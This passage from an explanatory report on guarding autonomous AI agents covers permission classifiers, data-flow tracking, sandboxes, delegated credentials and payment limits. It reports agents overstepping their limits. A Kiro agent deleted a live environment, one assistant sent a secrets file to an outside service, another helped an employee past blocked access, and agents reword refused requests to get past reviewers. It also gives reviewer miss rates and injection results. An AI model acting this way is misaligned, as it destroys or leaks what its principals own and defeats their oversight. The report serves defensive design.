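The two companies used different test sets, so the rows can't be used to rank their products. The 17% is based on about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 0.7% covers only attacks that try to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. With deletion and tampering included, auto-review missed 9.8%, though Trębacz and colleagues considered many of those cases too minor to block.

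In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to have the code's shared history overwritten, but the classifier sometimes treated that as permission. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on tasks where the user's permission was ambiguous. A summary, besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, reports that 93 of 253 actions that changed something never reached the classifier because they were file edits. If a program like the midnight one publishes the project folder, an unreviewed edit becomes public.

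Anthropic's later figures are better. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier and helped reduce its miss rate on synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. That result shows little about the reviewer, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Claude models even with permission checks off. Auto-review made a clearer difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with review. Anthropic commissioned both evaluations, and OpenAI had released a newer version of auto-review by the time the results came out.

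False alarms are less disruptive because both products return the reason for a refusal and let the agent look for a safer way. Both also stop after three refusals in a row, so that the agent can't keep rephrasing its request until one version gets through. OpenAI says that auto-review is not a deterministic guarantee and that attackers misled it into approving commands in the company's own tests. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

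### How small error rates add up

Suppose the website agent takes 10,000 actions in its 30 days, and one in 500 would do harm. That makes 20 harmful actions. If the reviewer misses each with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − *q*)²⁰.

If a check misses each harmful action independently with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of 20 harmful actions runs is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>20</sup>. This is about 18% when *q* is 1%, 69% at the 5.7% that auto mode missed in the synthetic data tests, and 98% at the 17% from the real cases. The expected number of harmful actions that run is 20*q*, or 3.4 in the last case.

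The independence assumption is doubtful. If the agent makes the same mistake 20 times, the reviewer may well give the same answer each time. In the extreme case, there is a 17% chance that all 20 get through and an 83% chance that none do. The expected number is still 3.4, but the company now faces a smaller chance of a much larger loss. An agent that rewords a refused request adds to the risk, because the reviewer could wrongly approve any of the new versions.

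At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the reviewer would also block about 40 of the 9,980 harmless actions. At a 17% miss rate, it would block about 17 harmful ones. An engineer who looks through the blocked actions would therefore find that roughly seven in ten were harmless, and could return to approving requests without reading them.

### Tracking where data came from

With rules, human approval or a second model, the check comes after the agent has read the planted text. CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, keeps that text away from the model that makes the plan. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes its two models. A privileged model turns the user's request into a short program of tool calls. A quarantined model reads untrusted material and returns structured values, such as the name of a broken page. An interpreter runs the program, tags each value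 according to its source, and compares the tags with the policy before every tool call. (The literature on CaMeL calls these tags "capabilities", a third use of that word.)

For the contact form, the program might read the report, find the page, repair it and email the engineer. The planted instruction can't add another email, because the privileged model never reads the report. The case is harder if the engineer also asks the agent to thank the customer at the address in the report, because an attacker could have supplied that address. The address is tagged as coming from an untrusted source, so the policy can allow a thank-you note to it but block any message that contains data from the orders database.

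This protection holds only if the tags, the policies and the interpreter are correct. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small programming language for agents with a formally verified interpreter, and its comparison with CaMeL found weaknesses in CaMeL's defences. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the restricted form of Python used for CaMeL's programs still has features that make it hard to prove in advance where data can go. CaMeL's policies also apply at one moment in a run. According to *CaMeLoT*, they cannot naturally express a requirement about a whole run, such as "every rented server is eventually shut down".

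Data tracking also makes some work harder. Shi and colleagues note that CaMeL reduces usefulness and requires developers to change the agent's internal structure. An instruction such as "do what is on my to-do list" is hard for CaMeL to handle, because the steps come from a document that the planning model does not read. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that its own agent could do some kinds of AgentDojo banking task only after the defences were relaxed, though the paper's language requires the programmer to write down each exception.

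### Confinement as the outer layer

All four methods depend on intercepting the action. A tool call named "run tests" may start a script that starts ten other programs, but the check on tool calls covers only the first request. Confinement by the operating system applies to all of these programs and can restrict which folders they read or write and which programs they start. Network rules can restrict which addresses they contact.

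Suppose the website's test suite contains a forgotten script that uploads error reports to an outside company. The rule on tool calls allows "run tests", and neither a reviewing model nor a tired engineer is likely to check what the script does. The upload will still fail if the network permits connections only to the mail service and the cloud provider.

Confinement has the opposite weakness, because the operating system handles requests such as "open this file" or "connect to this address", which don't show what the program is trying to achieve. A connection to the mail service looks much the same whether the message is a test or contains a month of orders. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also points out that once a sandbox permits email, it can't prevent a plausible message from carrying confidential data. A check on the tool call can at least read the recipient and the text.

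Some systems try to connect the two levels. Zhou and Zhang describe ceLLMate, which intercepts a browser's web requests and links them to actions such as making a purchase, and AgentBound, which confines the programs that supply an agent's tools. How well these work depends on how accurate the mapping is. If a shop changes its checkout page, an old description may no longer match the request that completes the order.

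*Running Codex safely* describes how OpenAI uses both layers internally. The sandbox determines where Codex can write and whether it can reach the network, and the approval policy determines when it must ask to go further. OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox if too many ordinary actions need review, and warns against exceptions as broad as "any command that begins with python", which often remove the protection. Anthropic considers sandboxing safe but laborious to maintain, because someone must configure it for each new task. Sandboxing also doesn't prevent harm inside the permitted area. An agent can delete every page in its own project folder without crossing any boundary, and auto-review would not examine the deletion.

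### Approvals that have gone stale

Suppose the engineer approves a message to 400 customers on Monday, and the agent schedules it for Friday. On Wednesday the engineer withdraws the offer in the message. The scheduled job needs no new tool call from the agent, so a check that examines only new calls will not stop it. Zhou and Zhang give a similar example, in which a changed contact or a withdrawn approval invalidates a queued message.

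The company can deal with this by checking twice, once when the agent schedules the message and again just before it is sent. For the second check, the software needs a record of what the engineer approved and under which version of the permission. If that version is no longer in force, or if the text or recipients have changed, the message waits for a new decision. The component that sends the message has to make the second check, because the agent may not be running on Friday.

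Retries are more difficult. Suppose the mail service doesn't reply and the engineer withdraws permission. The withdrawal prevents a second attempt, but the first message may already have gone out. Ordinary software attaches the same identifier to each attempt so that the service can recognise a duplicate. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may instead make a new plan after a timeout. It might split the message in two or use another tool, and the new attempt no longer carries the old identifier. Until the service confirms what happened, the safe course is to treat the message as possibly sent and count it against any limit.

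### Permission that does not carry to the next boundary

An agent with permission to read a document needs separate permission to pass it on. Zhou and Zhang treat reading records, sending them to a hosted service, sharing a draft with another agent and delivering the result as separate boundaries, each with its own decision.

Restrictions can also disappear between components that each work correctly. The company's policy might allow the agent to send one approved summary to one partner, Alice. When the software obtains a credential for the mail service, it may ask only for permission to send mail. The service then checks the credential, finds it valid and would deliver the summary to Bob just as readily. Zhou and Zhang state the condition that such a design violates. Let *P* be the policy, *M(P)* the credentials and checks that implement it, and 𝓔(*M(P)*) every effect that those controls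 allow. The function α translates these effects into the policy's own terms, such as sender, recipient and content. The condition is

α(𝓔(*M(P)*)) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧,

where ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits. A delivery to Bob is in the set on the left but not in the set on the right. The company can fix this by putting the restriction into the credential, if the service supports that, or by checking the recipient before the request reaches the service.

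To test the condition, someone has to know what each tool can do. Zhou and Zhang suggest "effect contracts", which describe what data a tool may read, where it may send that data and what changes it may make elsewhere. The check is too permissive if a contract omits an effect, and it blocks harmless work if the contract lists effects the tool can't have. The contract also has to be updated when the tool changes. For example, if a translation service starts forwarding text to a subcontractor, its name and arguments stay the same, but the old approval no longer covers everything it does.

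Summaries cause a similar loss. Suppose an engineer writes, "You may send this to Alice", and the agent's notes shorten this to "Engineer approved sending the report". Another agent that reads only the notes has no reason to think the approval was limited to Alice. The software can prevent this by keeping a link to the original approval and checking each delivery against its text.

### Watching the checks in use

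A refused call can be a false alarm, a mistake by the agent or a sign of planted text, so the reviewer needs to see the surrounding calls, especially what the agent did next. *Let the Agent Do It?* observes that agents look for another route after a refusal, which is helpful if the task permits one and overreach if the person objected to the purpose of the action. A refused email followed by an attempt to put the same data on a public page deserves a person's attention even if the software blocked both.

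Requests for wider access are a separate signal to monitor. In Shi and colleagues' tests, 6% of policy updates were requests for more access. A company can measure the normal share for its own agent and investigate a sudden rise. OpenAI tracks how often Codex requests to leave its sandbox, how many requests the reviewer refuses, how often users override the reviewer, and which commands the reviewer flags repeatedly. If the reviewer keeps flagging the same harmless command, a narrow rule for that command can reduce false alarms.

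Refusals and requests show only the actions that reached the check. To find actions that bypassed it, the company has to compare its record of approved calls with records that the agent can't edit, such as the mail provider's delivery log, the cloud provider's list of servers and the history of changes to the website. On day 12, the company's record shows one approved message to the engineer. If the mail provider's log lists two, either a retry sent the message twice or some program reached the mail service without passing the check.

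## Credentials and delegated identity

A service that receives a password, key or token looks up the account it belongs to and gives the caller that account's rights. An agent that signs in as a company's engineer therefore leaves the same log entries as the engineer. If the mail provider's log lists two messages and the company approved only one, the log is little help in finding out who sent the other.

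The company also can't restrict such an agent without restricting the engineer whose account it uses. If it changes the password to stop the agent, it locks her out too.

@IT's *「本番データベースが消えた」だけじゃない、AIコーディングエージェントがやらかした暴走“6選* (2026) relays a warning from the software company Docker that coding agents inherit all their user's permissions, including cloud credentials and connections to live databases. Docker describes a December 2025 incident in which an Amazon engineer asked the company's Kiro agent to fix a minor bug in a cost-reporting service. Kiro had an operator's permissions and deleted the whole live environment in order to rebuild it, which took the service down for 13 hours in a Chinese region. Docker has an interest in telling the story because it sells sandboxes for agents, but fixing a minor bug doesn't require the right to delete a live environment.

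### A token for the agent

OAuth is a widely used standard for letting a program act for a user without the user's password. For example, the engineer could use it to let the website agent send test messages from her work account.

1. The harness opens the mail provider's login page in her browser. It identifies itself as the website agent and asks for one permission, to send mail.
2. She signs in on the provider's own page, so the agent never handles her password. The page shows which program wants which permission, and she consents.
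3. The provider returns a one-time code. The harness exchanges the code for an access token and proves that it is the program that made the original request.
4. The harness attaches the token to each request to send a message.
5. The mail service checks the token before it sends anything.

A token that separates the agent from the engineer has these fields:

| Field | Value on day 12 | What the mail service checks |
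|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The provider's login server | The signature is genuine and comes from a trusted issuer |
| User | The engineer | She still has the right to send mail |
| Actor | The website agent | Nobody has blocked this agent |
| Audience | The mail service | The token is meant for this service |
| Scope | Send mail | The request is to send, and not to read or delete |
| Expiry | 15:00 | That time has not passed |

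If a token names both the engineer and her agent, the log can show that the agent sent a message for her, and the company can block the agent while she keeps working. The actor field, which names the agent, comes from OAuth's 2020 standard for exchanging one token for another. But OAuth lets providers choose the format of their access tokens, and if a token names only the user, the log can't distinguish her actions from the agent's, just as it couldn't if they shared a password.

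The audience matters when several services trust the same issuer. If the agent mistakenly sends its mail token to a translation service, that service could otherwise use the token to send messages through the mail service.

The agent can perform at most the operations that are both open to the engineer and within the scope. When she loses access to a mailbox, the agent should lose it too. This works only if the service checks her current rights at each request, because a token may list rights that the company has withdrawn since the token was issued.

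Scopes are often broad, like the permission to send mail that would have let Alice's summary reach Bob. Zhou and Zhang note that the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools, standardise only coarse scopes. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a permission specify details such as a recipient or an amount, if the service supports it.

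### An identity for the running program

No engineer is there to sign in at two in the morning, so the agent's software needs its own way to prove which program it is. A password in a configuration file would work for anyone who copied the file. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, instead gives a running program a cryptographic identity. SPIRE, software that implements SPIFFE, inspects the program from outside, for example by checking which account it runs under and which software image it started from. If these match a registered entry, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate or token. The identity belongs to the program regardless of what instructions the model inside is following, and two tasks that share a process share an identity. The company therefore still needs a separate record linking the program to the engineer and to the night's work.

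### Passing on less than one holds

On day 12, a customer complains that the broken contact form lost a question about order 4417. The website agent has permission to read the orders database, and it delegates the lookup to a helper agent. If the website agent shared its own token with the helper, the helper could read every order until day 30.

Instead of asking the issuer for a narrower token, the website agent can make one itself if the tokens are macaroons, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Macaroons*. Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a key and a text. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but without the key no one can practically produce a valid code for a new text or recover the key from a code.

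Let *K* be a secret key that only the orders service holds, and let *id* be the token's identifier. The service first computes

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*).

Each restriction, called a caveat, then uses the previous code as its key:

*s*ᵢ₊₁ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ, *caveat*ᵢ).

The delegation has two steps.

1. The orders service writes *caveat*₀, "read only, until the end of day 30", and computes *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *caveat*₀). It gives the website agent *id*, *caveat*₀ and *s*₁, and keeps *s*₀ to itself.
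2. The website agent writes *caveat*₁, "order 4417 only, until 15:00 on day 12", and computes *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, *caveat*₁). It gives the helper *id*, both caveats and *s*₂, but not *s*₁.

When the helper asks for the order, the service recomputes all three codes, starting from *K*. If its *s*₂ matches the helper's, nobody has altered the caveats, and the service checks the request against both caveats.

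To remove *caveat*₁, the helper would need *s*₁, which it never received and can't derive from *s*₂. If it changes 4417 to 4418, the codes no longer match. It can add a third caveat and pass the token on, but a generous one such as "until day 60" has no effect because the earlier limits still apply. If *A(c)* is the set of requests that satisfy caveat *c*, the helper's token allows

*A*(*caveat*₀) ∩ *A*(*caveat*₁) ⊆ *A*(*caveat*₀).

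This guarantee depends on the website agent keeping *s*₁ away from the helper. If the stronger token is in a folder the two agents share, the helper can use that token instead. Anyone who copies the helper's token can use it until 15:00, unless another caveat requires proof of identity.

Caveats also don't track cumulative use. If a caveat allows spending "up to $50" and the website agent gives copies of the token to four helpers, they could spend $200 between them. To prevent this, the service has to keep one running total for all tokens with the same *id*.

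Agent systems have begun to use such tokens. CAPMAS, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, matches permissions to the meaning of the task and puts them into macaroons. AIP uses signed credentials to tie delegated authority to particular calls. Zhou and Zhang point out that choosing the scope may depend on a model. The cryptography stops a later holder from widening the scope, but it can't correct an initial scope that was too wide.

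### Keeping the secret outside the agent

An agent can copy even a narrowly scoped token into its notes, a log or an email, because the token is text. A credential proxy avoids this by keeping the real secret outside the agent's sandbox and adding it to approved requests as they leave.

Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a version in which the sandbox contains only a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`. The website agent's request for a server goes to a proxy on the host machine, which checks the destination, swaps the placeholder for the real key and forwards the request. An agent that follows a planted instruction to reveal its cloud key can therefore reveal only the placeholder. Lens' *Credential Bindings* explains how a proxy can edit encrypted traffic. The proxy ends the agent's encrypted connection using a certificate created inside the sandbox system, adds the credential, and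 opens a new encrypted connection to the real service.

The agent can still do whatever the key permits, as long as its requests go through the proxy. In Docker, for example, a sandbox can use the developer's SSH keys, which prove identity to code repositories and other machines, but can't read or copy them. Programs in the sandbox send signing requests to the host, which holds the keys. This protects the key from theft, but a program that can obtain any signature it requests has much of the key's authority.

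The company therefore has to restrict the key as well. For calls to the company's own service, LangChain's *sandbox auth proxy* can let the sandbox inherit all the caller's delegable permissions or give it only those on an explicit list. Inheriting them all hides the secret but still gives the sandbox much of the excess authority it would have with a borrowed login. SUDP, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, is stricter than a proxy that checks only destinations. The user approves a standardised description of one operation, and a custodian that holds the credential carries out only the matching operation.

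Docker's default settings weaken the separation by making stored service secrets available to every sandbox, so the helper's sandbox could use the website agent's keys unless somebody restricts them. A service might also repeat a secret in its reply, for instance in an error message. For one type of secret, Docker's proxy masks any copies it finds in replies, but Docker warns that the filter can't recognise every form a secret might take.

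### A missing check in Docker Sandboxes

The list of approved destinations is a proxy's most important setting, because sending a real key to the wrong server exposes the key. Docker distributes agent set-ups as "kits", which declare the services they use. A developer who installs another company's kit approves the credentials it may use and the domains that may receive them. In August 2026, Docker told users that its software would ask for approval again if a kit requested domains that were not already approved.

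Peyton Kennedy of the security firm Endor Labs found that this protection was incomplete. According to PCQuest, the software did not properly enforce the approved destinations after a third-party kit changed, so a compromised kit could expose a real key without a new request for approval. The flaw, CVE-2026-136998, affected versions from 0.43.0 until Docker fixed it in 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026. It applied to 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. Kennedy demonstrated it with a test credential, and the published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation.

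The proxy outside the sandbox would have sent the key, so this could happen even with the sandbox's isolation intact. As with the stale approval for Friday's email, the software applied a developer's approval of one configuration to another. IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* reports that the new version compares the destination with separate lists for API keys and OAuth tokens. The new version treats an approval with no destinations as missing, so an incomplete record now leads to a refusal.

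A company that uses a credential proxy can test for this kind of fault by changing the destination in a test copy of an approved set-up, using a dummy key, and checking that the proxy withholds the key until somebody approves the change. It can also set a separate network filter to allow only the same short list of destinations, so that one missing check is not enough to expose a key. ETDI, another system in the survey, has tool providers sign each version of a tool's definition, so that the company can compare a changed tool with the version it approved.

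### Credentials the agent finds

The controls described so far apply to credentials that somebody gave the agent. Suppose the website agent's token allows it only to send mail, but an old configuration file contains a cloud administrator's key. If the agent uses that key, the cloud provider applies the administrator's rights and never receives the mail token. The envelope check can also miss this, because the agent gained the key without requesting it.

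Agents come across credentials in ordinary work. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case reported by NordLayer, which sells tools for monitoring company systems. An engineer asked a coding assistant to review software changes, and the project's instructions directed it to a file for an access token. The file also held production passwords and credentials for two other internal systems. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. When a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant read all the computer's environment variables and exposed more passwords. In a second case, an assistant helped an employee reach internal documents that the assistant's official connection appeared to block.

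The security company GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, according to @IT. Commits made with AI assistance leaked secrets at more than twice the rate of commits by people alone, although the comparison doesn't establish that the AI caused the leaks.

The restraints on a found credential are in the agent's surroundings and at the service that accepts the credential.

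| Where | Control | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Files and variables | Keep secrets out of everything the agent can read | Someone adds a secret later, or it arrives in a download |
| Network | Allow connections only to listed destinations | The found key works at an allowed destination |
| Proxy | Replace any credential the agent sends with its assigned one | Some requests pass without replacement |
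| Service | Restrict what each key can do and from where | The key belongs to someone who has not restricted it |

A network rule won't stop the website agent from using the administrator's key with its cloud provider, because the agent must be able to reach that provider. A proxy will stop this if it overwrites the credential on every request to the provider. Docker's proxy does so for encrypted requests to services that the kit declares. It does not remove credentials that the agent supplies itself on unencrypted requests, so the company should block unencrypted connections.

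The company can limit credentials at the service by tying each access token to a private key that stays on one machine, which makes a copied token useless elsewhere, and by giving each API key few permissions. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports an experiment that supports restricting permissions. Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 software packages containing decoy keys for Amazon's cloud (AWS), OpenAI and Anthropic. Automated scanners emptied the balances behind the OpenAI and Anthropic keys, but in a second round none of the keys with restricted permissions received a call that consumed model tokens. These scanners were searching for keys to exploit, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary agent would use a key it finds.

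A short expiry gives limited protection once a credential has been published. In the first round, scanners used all 100 AWS keys within 15 minutes of publication, and half of them within 51 seconds, so a fresh one-hour token would have been just as exposed.

If an agent finds someone else's key on a public website, the company running the agent cannot change what the key permits. It can only restrict where the agent connects and which credentials leave its network. The company can also tell the agent that finding a key is not permission to use it, but this instruction cannot replace those restrictions.

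### NIST's draft, and agents from outside

The US standards institute NIST has begun to consider how existing identity standards apply to agents. In their February 2026 draft, Booth and colleagues plan a demonstration project for agents inside organisations, where the owner can see and control both the agents and the systems they use. Their three suggested settings are everyday office work, security analysis and software development, which would include the website agent. The draft leaves external agents from untrusted sources to possible later work, so it does not yet help a shop that receives orders from a stranger's agent.

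The standards under consideration cover different parts of the problem:

- OAuth handles delegated permissions, and OpenID Connect adds information about who signed in.
- MCP connects agents to tools and relies on those two for access.
- SPIFFE and SPIRE identify running programs.
- SCIM automates creating, updating and removing identities across systems. It neither authenticates anyone nor grants access.
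- Next Generation Access Control represents users, objects and policies as one graph, with built-in support for delegation and for policies that change after an event.

Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should last or exist only for one task, and what counts as strong authentication for an agent. They also ask how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, and how a tamper-proof log can tie that action to a person's approval. Another question is whether an engineer may see an answer that an agent compiles from records she can access, if the answer is more sensitive than anything she is otherwise allowed to see. A token that lists permissions one by one doesn't settle this.

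The comment period ended on 2 April 2026 and drew more than 600 formal responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk for 10 November, still described the demonstration project as planned. Companies therefore have a list of candidate standards from NIST but no tested design from this project.

For the wider case, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect with three linked tokens. One identifies the user, one identifies and describes the agent, and a delegation token records that the user authorised the agent within stated limits. If the website agent contacted an outside supplier, the supplier could verify the engineer's delegation without treating the agent as the engineer herself.

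The supplier would still have to trust whoever issued the tokens and enforce the limits in its own software. South and colleagues also suggest translating permissions from ordinary language into access rules, which can lose part of the meaning, as the first Cedar rule did. A valid delegation shows only that the engineer authorised the agent, not that she wanted a particular order.

### Watching credentials in use

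To monitor credentials, the company needs the issuer to record each token's user, agent, audience, scope and expiry. Each service must record the operation, time and network address of every use. If both records include the token's identifier, the company can match every use to a grant. For the helper's lookup of order 4417, the record should identify the helper and the website agent, so that an investigator can follow the chain back to the engineer.

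On day 12, the issuer's log shows one mail token for the website agent, and the mail service's log shows its use at 14:10 from the agent's machine. A second use at 14:12 from an unknown address suggests someone copied the token. A use with no matching grant may mean someone found an older key. The company should look closely at any token created shortly after a refusal, especially if it gives access to the same data.

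An unexpected address is harder to interpret when an agent runs on rented servers, because a new server usually has a new address. If all the agent's traffic leaves through one proxy with a fixed address, any use of its credentials from another address stands out.

The proxy needs its own log showing which credential it added, for which destination and under which approval, without including the secret itself. IT之家 reports that, with the Docker flaw, the policy log recorded that a connection was allowed but not that the proxy had added a key to it.

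Heavy misuse of a leaked key can begin weeks after the leak. In the Stony Brook experiment, scanners tested the OpenAI keys soon after publication and then stopped using them. About a month after the last upload, one key received 143 requests in less than 24 hours, which used more than 18 million input tokens and emptied the account. The researchers suspect that someone had sold the key in the meantime. A company that discovers a leak should replace the key at once, even if it finds no misuse in its logs.

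Decoy credentials give a more direct warning. The company puts a key with no useful rights where nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, such as an old configuration file in the website agent's project folder. Any attempt to use the key triggers an alert. In the experiment, about half of the addresses that tried the AWS keys sent only requests to identify the account the key belonged to, so the alert has to cover these harmless-looking requests.

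A decoy that triggers an alert only when someone logs in will miss an agent that only reads and forwards secrets, as the assistant in NordLayer's first case did. Because the company knows the decoy's exact text, it can also search outgoing traffic for that text. This would catch a plain copy of the file sent to an outside service, but could miss one that the agent had summarised, encoded or split across several messages.

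## Spending and payment limits

A proxy can keep a card number out of the agent's sandbox, as it can any other credential, but this doesn't limit what the agent buys. Somebody still has to check each payment against the task, keep a running total, and get the money back when a payment goes wrong. Who can do these things depends on how the agent pays.

### Four ways to pay

The simplest way for an agent to pay is with a stored card. The company saves its card with a merchant, and the agent uses it as an employee would. The bank that issued the card sees the merchant and the amount but not the task, so it will usually approve any purchase that is within the card's limit and doesn't look like fraud.

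A restricted card token replaces the card number and works only under set conditions, such as at one merchant, up to a maximum amount and before an expiry date. A token restricted to a picture library will not work at an electronics shop.

A mandate is a signed statement of what the agent may buy. Google announced the best-known system that uses mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is now taking over its standardisation. AP2 relies on a card or another payment method to move the money.

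The fourth method is a cryptocurrency wallet, usually with x402, a protocol that began at the crypto exchange Coinbase. The agent requests a web page or data, and the server replies with a price. The agent's software then repeats the request with a signed payment, often in USDC, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar. A company called a facilitator can check the signature and submit the payment to a blockchain, where it settles in about a second.

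| Method | Who can refuse a payment | Who can reverse it | Identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored card | Merchant, card network, issuing bank | The bank, through a chargeback, or the merchant, through a refund | The bank checks the cardholder |
| Restricted card token | The same firms, which also enforce the token's conditions | As for a stored card | As for a stored card |
| AP2 mandate | Every firm that has to check the mandate, and the issuing bank | Depends on the payment method underneath | Depends on the payment method underneath |
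| x402 wallet | The seller, the facilitator, or the software that signs for the wallet | Nobody, though the seller can send the money back | Possibly none |

x402 has no equivalent of a chargeback, which lets a bank take a disputed payment back from the merchant. According to Coinbase's *FAQ*, a refund is a new transfer from the seller. The buyer therefore has to choose carefully whom to pay, and limits set before the payment matter more than they do with a card.

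### An AP2 purchase, from intent to receipt

On day 14, the shop's engineer wants a new photograph for the website. She will accept either of two pictures, from either of two picture libraries, for at most $40. The agent works at night, so she can't approve the final order. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out the steps for this case.

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. The checkout mandate lists the acceptable pictures and merchants. The payment mandate gives the $40 maximum, the allowed payees and the card.
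2. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model behind it, shows her the terms. She confirms with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates. They contain the agent's public key, so that no one else can use them. The engineer goes home.
3. The agent finds one of the pictures for $35. The merchant signs a checkout that lists the picture and the price.
4. The agent's key signs two "closed" mandates for this exact checkout. Each contains a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text.
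5. The credential provider, for example a digital wallet company, compares the closed payment mandate with the open one and releases a payment token for this purchase.
6. The merchant makes the same comparison for the checkout mandates and passes the token to its payment processor. The processor checks that the payment belongs to this checkout.
7. The card's issuer approves the payment, refuses it or asks the engineer to confirm. If it approves, the processor signs a payment receipt and the merchant signs a checkout receipt with an order number.

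If the merchant can't tell whether the order fits the user's terms, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the final cart.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires all these checks to run in fixed code, even at a firm that otherwise communicates through an agent. It also recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. The sample mandates in the documentation last one hour.

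### What the signatures prove

Together, the signatures show that someone with the right key approved the $40 limit, that the merchant offered this picture for $35, and that nobody has changed either document since. The company can use them as evidence in a dispute.

They don't always show that the engineer herself signed, because AP2 also allows the company that supplies the agent to sign with its own key. The merchant then relies on that company's word that she consented. They also don't show that she read the screen or that the picture was a good choice.

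AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. A planted instruction may therefore still determine which picture the agent buys, but the payment can't exceed $40 or go to an unlisted merchant. The agent's signature proves less than the others, because if the model can have anything signed on request, a valid signature shows only that the model asked for it. AP2 suggests having fixed code check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it.

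Zhu and Wang point out that a valid payment also doesn't mean the agent may use what it bought, because the same order can provide a server with much wider access than the task needs.

Unclear or mismatched units can also make a limit wrong. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum for one payment as a whole number of cents, but the example beside that definition is "100.50". The budget field doesn't specify a unit. A limit of 10,000 is $100 in software that counts in cents, but one cent in Coinbase's sample code for x402, because USDC software counts in millionths of a dollar. The company should test each limit with one payment just above it and one just below.

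### Two copies of the agent, one budget

The website agent's budget for the 30 days is $200, and it has spent $100. The company runs two copies of the agent on the same night, and each tries to make a $60 purchase. Both copies read the $100 total from the ledger, calculate that 100 + 60 ≤ 200, and pay. Each check was correct, but the two purchases bring the total to $220.

The fault is the gap between reading the balance and recording the payment. To close it, the ledger has to reserve the money before the agent pays. With *B* for the budget and *r* for the requested amount, a reservation succeeds only if

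spent + reserved + *r* ≤ *B*.

The ledger must make this check and add *r* to the reserved total in one atomic step, meaning that no other request can come in between. In an ordinary database, one statement does both, here in cents:

```
UPDATE budget
SET reserved = reserved + 6000
WHERE id = 'website'
  AND spent + reserved + 6000 <= 20000;
```

If the statement changes one row, the agent may pay. If it changes none, the software refuses the purchase.

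| Event | Check | Spent | Reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | $100 | $0 |
| Copy 1 requests $60 | 100 + 0 + 60 = 160, accepted | $100 | $60 |
| Copy 2 requests $60 | 100 + 60 + 60 = 220, refused | $100 | $60 |
| Copy 1's payment settles at $57 | | $157 | $0 |
| Copy 2 requests $43 | 157 + 0 + 43 = 200, accepted | $157 | $43 |

Spending can't exceed *B* under this rule as long as every payment has a reservation and no final charge exceeds its reservation. Some x402 sellers charge by use, for example by computing time, and the buyer authorises a maximum in advance. The ledger should then reserve that maximum.

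When the outcome of a payment is unknown, Coinbase's software keeps the money reserved against the agent's limit, so the agent may spend less than its limit but not more. Coinbase also warns that a buyer who creates a new payment while the first is pending may pay twice. The agent should find out what happened to the first payment before it tries again.

Developers easily get the atomic step wrong. According to the documentation for tx402, a small Python payment package on PyPI, this is the rule that a custom ledger is most likely to break. The package's test sends twenty simultaneous reservations to a ledger with a cap of five units.

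AP2's budget rule is weaker than the formula above. It adds the requested amount to the sum of earlier closed mandates, compares the result with the maximum, and updates the total after approval. AP2 doesn't require the comparison and the update to be one step, so two simultaneous requests could both pass. A separate rule forbids an agent from using an open mandate again until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt was rejected. But this rule depends on the agent's software, and AP2 lets payment firms choose whether to reject overlapping mandates.

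### Why a cap on each payment is not enough

A cap on each payment limits an agent's total spending only if the number of payments is also limited. With a cap of *c* and *n* payments, the agent can spend up to *n* × *c*. For example, if a company caps each payment at $50, an agent can still buy a $180 item in four instalments of $45. This can happen without any intent to evade the cap, because many sellers bill in instalments anyway. x402 makes the problem worse because its payments can be tiny. Even a cap of one cent allows an agent to spend $100 over 10,000 requests.

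A limit per day has a similar weakness. At $10 a day, the website agent could spend $300 in 30 days, well over its $200 budget. A daily limit still slows the spending caused by a mistake until somebody notices it, but the company also needs a limit on the total.

If an agent has a separate budget for each payee, adding a payee raises the total it can spend, even if no one has approved a larger sum. To prevent this, the payment company Dakota lets a customer add a payee to an agent's spending rule only if the rule has an overall ceiling on the amount or number of payments.

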